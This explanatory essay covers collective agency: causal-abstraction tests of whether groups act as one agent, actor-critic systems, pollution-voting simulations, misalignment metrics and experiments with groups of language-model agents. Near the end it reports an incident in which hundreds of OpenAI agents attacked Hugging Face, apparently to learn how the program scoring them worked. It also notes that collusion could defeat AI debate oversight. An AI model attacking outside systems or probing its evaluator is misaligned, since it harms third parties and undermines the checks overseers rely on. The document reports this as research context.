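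New knowledge can also undermine the goal itself. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is for his soul to reach heaven, and who later concludes that neither exists. He could drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding suffering in this life. A charity founded to treat a disease faces a similar choice when a vaccine eradicates the disease. If the charter gives the trustees a procedure for choosing a new purpose, the charity can continue as the same group with a different goal. Otherwise, the trustees have to start bargaining over, and the result may depend on who the trustees are at the time.

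## How can one tell whether a real group acts as one agent?

An outsider can seldom check whether a group has settled weights, honest members and binding commitments, but can more easily watch what the group does when something changes. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) build a test on this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one goal-directed agent correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. An *intervention* is a change from outside, such as a council closing the beach where a firm sells ice cream. The test does not use charters or discussions, which matter a great deal in Pettit's account.

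### Replacing several agents with one

Suppose Gina sets the prices at their café and Hal orders the ice cream. A *causal game* represents this as a diagram with a node for each decision, chance event (such as the weather) and person's payoff, and an arrow wherever one of these affects another. Jørgensen and colleagues add a second layer containing the rule behind each node. The rule for the weather is the chance of rain, and the rule for Hal's order is his policy, such as 40 tubs on dry days and 10 on wet ones. Some rules depend on others. If the supplier stops taking back unsold tubs, for example, Hal may order fewer whatever the weather.

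In this framework, an agent is a decision rule that is always a best response to the other rules, given some utility function. Any behaviour is a best response for someone indifferent to everything, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if some change in the other rules makes it behave differently.

The simpler model replaces Gina and Hal with "the café". *Causal abstraction* is a way of checking that nothing important has gone missing:

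1. Match each part of the simple model to parts of the detailed one. The café's decision corresponds to Gina's price and Hal's order together.
2. Choose how to translate values. A price of £3 and an order of 40 tubs become one joint plan.
3. Choose how to translate interventions. A sugar tax raises the café's costs in both models.
4. Make an intervention in the detailed model and translate the result. Then translate the intervention and make it in the simple model. Both routes must give the same probabilities, whichever intervention we choose.

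If the simple model passes and its single decision-maker always maximizes some utility function, the café counts as a collective agent with that goal.

### A goal that neither part has

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to *actor-critic* systems, a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part, the actor, chooses an action, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction, and the critic's payoff rises as its error shrinks. Neither part's payoff is the reward itself, but the whole system seems to pursue the reward.

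Suppose such a system drives a delivery robot, which gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it arrives on time and with probability 0.1 if it arrives late.

| Road | Chance of arriving on time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hill road | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
| River road | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
| River road after a flood | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |

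The critic is scored on its squared error, so its best predictions are the expected rewards, 0.26 for the hill road and 0.66 for the river road. The actor therefore takes the river road. After a flood, the critic's best prediction for the river road falls to 0.18, and the actor takes the hill road. A single agent maximising the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in a one-step problem with two actions and two states, so the actor and critic together form a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

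A standard method for reading incentives off a diagram suggests that neither part of the system has a reason to influence whether the robot arrives on time. In 2023 Kenton and colleagues proposed treating the two parts as one agent, which does have such a reason, but they didn't explain what would justify this. The one-agent model is justified because it correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

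The proof covers interventions on the roads, the rewards and the action, but not on the critic, which has no counterpart in the simple model. If an engineer froze the critic before the flood, the actor would keep taking the river road, so its expected reward would be 0.18 instead of 0.26. Similarly, we might predict a firm's behaviour well by treating it as a single profit-maximiser, but those predictions might fail if its accounts department stopped reporting losses.

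### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't form a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, each member follows a rule that never changes, whatever happens to the other rules. Second, the simple model keeps all the information about the inputs to those rules. Third, each intervention in the simple model matches a possible intervention in the detailed model.

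A town's traffic lights might turn green whenever a sensor detects a waiting vehicle. The lights respond to traffic, but always by the same rule, so if the council closes the road beyond a junction, they keep sending vehicles into a dead end. Connecting more lights of this kind won't produce an agent that aims to keep traffic moving. But if an engineer adjusts the lights every month to suit whichever roads are open, their rules change and the theorem no longer applies.

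The condition about information keeps us from mistaking a change in traffic for a change in policy. Suppose the lights stay green longer for buses than for cars, but the simple model records only "vehicles". When more buses use the road, the average green light lasts longer, so the network seems to have changed its policy even though each light follows the same rule as before.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help people who use AI systems to check other AI systems. For example, two systems might debate a question in front of a judge. This works only if the systems don't collude. But members that learn or adapt to one another don't have fixed rules, so the theorem can't rule out collusion among them, where it is most worrying.

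A group can fail the test even if all its members want the same thing. Suppose the café can open only if both Gina and Hal turn up. Each of them gets a utility of 2 if both come on Saturday, 1 if both come on Sunday, and 0 if they choose different days. A single agent in charge of both would always choose Saturday. But the pair may end up choosing Sunday, because if each expects the other to come that day, neither can gain by switching alone.

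If each instead assumed that the other would adapt to their choice, both would choose Saturday and the pair would pass. A shared goal is therefore not enough for collective agency, which also depends on how the members reason about each other.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Members with different goals can pass the test if their group rule combines those goals suitably. Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is

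aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first two describe how much a citizen benefits from pollution at home and how quickly the benefit fades, and d describes how much the citizen minds the worldwide total.

The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country's best level of pollution is then

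q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

The interventions reduce a, citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate these reductions into changes in each country's A/B, and tested it on 500 others.

They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total reported utility. Payments like those in the Gina and Hal example give citizens a reason to report truthfully. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and adopts that citizen's preferred level.

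For example, suppose a country has three citizens with the same b who don't mind the worldwide total. They prefer pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6 respectively. A campaign then persuades the third citizen to prefer 3.

| Voting rule | Pollution before the campaign | Pollution after it |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 3 | 2 |
| Median voting | 2 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

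In the full simulation, the baseline always predicts the pollution levels that the countries would choose without any intervention. For the random dictator, it predicts the average of those levels. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
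| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves result was certain to be good, because each country maximises the sum of its citizens' utility functions, and that sum has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect translation.

Median voting is a harder case because citizens differ in how much they mind total pollution, so the median citizen may change when other countries pollute more. A single utility function of this form might therefore fit a country only approximately, but the model still removes most of the error.

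The random dictator fails for a different reason. On each draw, every country does exactly what one person wants, so it has a clear goal, but nobody can tell in advance whose. The definition of a collective agent compares probabilities, so a model in which the country has a randomly drawn goal might pass. But the simulation scores single predictions, and no single prediction can be accurate when the outcome depends heavily on the draw.

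The success of the other two rules is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. Once D/B is fixed, the formula for q can match any set of pollution levels with a suitable A/B for each country, and the network could set these values freely for each intervention. It therefore only had to learn how citizens' tastes affect pollution, which it might have done for many predictable voting rules, whether or not the countries had stable goals. This is a milder form of the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function.

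A more demanding test would estimate a country's goal once, then use it to predict how the country responds when a neighbour adopts a new pollution limit. Jørgensen and colleagues mention such questions as a possible use of their models, but they present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. The errors in the table don't measure how well the models predict such responses.

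It also relies on assumptions that real countries may not meet. It assumes that citizens' utility functions have the convenient form above, with numbers drawn at random from narrow ranges. It assumes that the interventions change a country's A/B but not its D/B, which is known to be true only for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves. It also treats the countries as always in equilibrium, meaning that each has already responded fully to the others, whereas a real government may take years to respond and may be voted out before it does.

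### Disagreement is not the same as lack of direction

It might seem simpler to measure how much the members disagree. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure conflict as the probability that two members drawn at random have incompatible goals. If nobody holds more than one goal and any two different goals are incompatible, this is

2 × (number of pairs with different goals) / (n(n − 1)),

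where n is the number of members. In a group of ten, suppose five members want one thing, three want another and two want a third. There are 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 31 pairs with different goals, so the score is 62/90, or about 0.69.

If goals conflict only partly, Kierans and colleagues weight each pair of members by the probability that their goals are incompatible. To combine several issues, they also weight each pair by the geometric mean of how much the two members care about the issue, then average over the issues. A dispute therefore adds nothing to the score if one side doesn't care about it. In a large group divided evenly among k incompatible goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two goals and 3/4 for four.

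The score describes the members but not the rule the group uses to decide. If we treat the three parties in the 1982 Bundestag as having incompatible goals, the score is about 0.59 both before and after the change of chancellor, because the deputies were the same. Gina and Hal score 0 when they both want to open on Saturday, although they may end up stuck with Sunday. In the pollution simulation, the same citizens form a predictable agent under one voting rule and an unpredictable one under another. The measure may help show where bargaining will be difficult, but we can't use it to predict which direction the group will take.

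### Groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents should be easier to test than parliaments, because a researcher can change their instructions and run the same decision again. Yet no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given agents based on language models (the systems behind chatbots) different goals and checked whether their joint choices fit a single ranking as the options changed. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers routinely test individual models but have explored the consequences of their collective behaviour much less.

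Some tests measure something close to consistency but different from it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) scores "collective rationality" by how efficiently agents cooperate in standard games and how accurately groups answer questions. A group could do well on both measures and still cycle among three budgets.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collaborative settings, where all agents share an objective, from mixed-motive ones, where their own goals may conflict. In its example of a mixed-motive setting, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company all want to deliver aid after an earthquake, but each government also prefers to help its own citizens first. The most direct evidence about whether AI agents form a collective comes from collaborative settings.

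In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react to "too low" the same way, the next total overshoots, so they do better by taking on different roles.

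Riedl measured how well the group's current error predicted its next one, then subtracted how well each member's guess alone predicted it. A positive result means the group's total carries information that the individual guesses don't. The median was above zero after corrections for bias in the estimates. But in one version of the test, only about 3.5% of groups gave a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The results were highly significant only when Riedl combined all the groups.

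The instructions made a clearer difference.

| Instructions | Can three members' guesses together predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | No reliable sign of it |
| Rules and a personality for each agent | No reliable sign of it |
| Rules, personalities and advice to consider what others might do | Yes |

The groups with the extra advice were more predictable as groups, but their success rate did not differ significantly. Riedl notes that this kind of structure also appears in simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion, and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. It doesn't imply a goal either. Riedl's method shows whether the parts are linked, while the causal test also requires the whole to respond to changes as one goal-directed agent would.

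Group size may also matter. In Riedl's preliminary trials, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that the biases of groups of language models can change non-linearly as the groups grow, so results for ten agents may not hold for a thousand.

A much larger group acted together outside a laboratory game in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 700 of about 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the program scoring their work operated. The agents shared a task, so the case is evidence of coordination,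 but not of a group reconciling different goals.

### When AI agents have different priorities

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing different goals. Language models took the roles of intake staff, provider and scheduler at an outpatient clinic. On a scale from 1 to 9, each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging either numbers alone or numbers with arguments. For comparison, the researchers also averaged the original ratings.

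Discussion sometimes erased or even reversed the differences between the roles, while averaging preserved them. Discussion could also make the ratings less responsive to conditions at the clinic. A group that agrees after such a discussion may seem to have compromised when its members have only stopped representing different interests. An observer who saw only the final ratings couldn't tell which had happened.

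In a second experiment, agents with the perspectives of patients, physicians and operations staff chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Taking the plans' outcomes into account predicted new choices better than the order alone in only two of six combinations of model and role. If the members' choices are this unstable, it will be hard to identify a stable goal for their group. All the models were from the Qwen3.5 family, so other models might behave differently.

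People could also leave the decision to one model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models 600 sets of conflicting preferences in each of two settings and explicitly let them decide for the group. The table shows how often their choices matched an additive rule when a rival rule gave a different answer.

| Model | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 79.2% | 58.3% |
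| Claude | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen | 81.0% | 86.0% |

The same group might therefore get different decisions from different models, and an observer who assumed that models always use the additive rule would often be wrong. Choosing a model is like choosing a group rule, although the members may not realise they are choosing a rule.

A test of consistency also has to allow for noise. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) estimates that agents based on GPT-4 choose between coalitions almost at random when the values per member differ by less than about 0.15, or about 0.22 for Llama-3. Newer models may have lower thresholds, but a cycle among nearly equal options would still be weak evidence that a group has no ranking.

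*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes two ways a chooser with transitive preferences can give varying answers. The chooser may have one ordering and sometimes make mistakes, or it may have several orderings and use different ones at different times. A group that draws a new dictator for each decision fits the second description exactly.

Offering such a group the same choices many times can help to distinguish it from one with a voting cycle. With the three friends who disagreed about Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, one would add up how often the group chooses Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam.

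| Group rule | Frequency of each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New random dictator for each pair | 2/3 | 2 |
| Majority vote on each pair | 1 | 3 |

Any transitive ordering agrees with at most two of these three choices, so a group that only switches between transitive orderings, in the same proportions for every pair, can't have a total above 2. If a group of AI agents repeatedly produced a total close to 3, switching between its members' rankings couldn't explain it.
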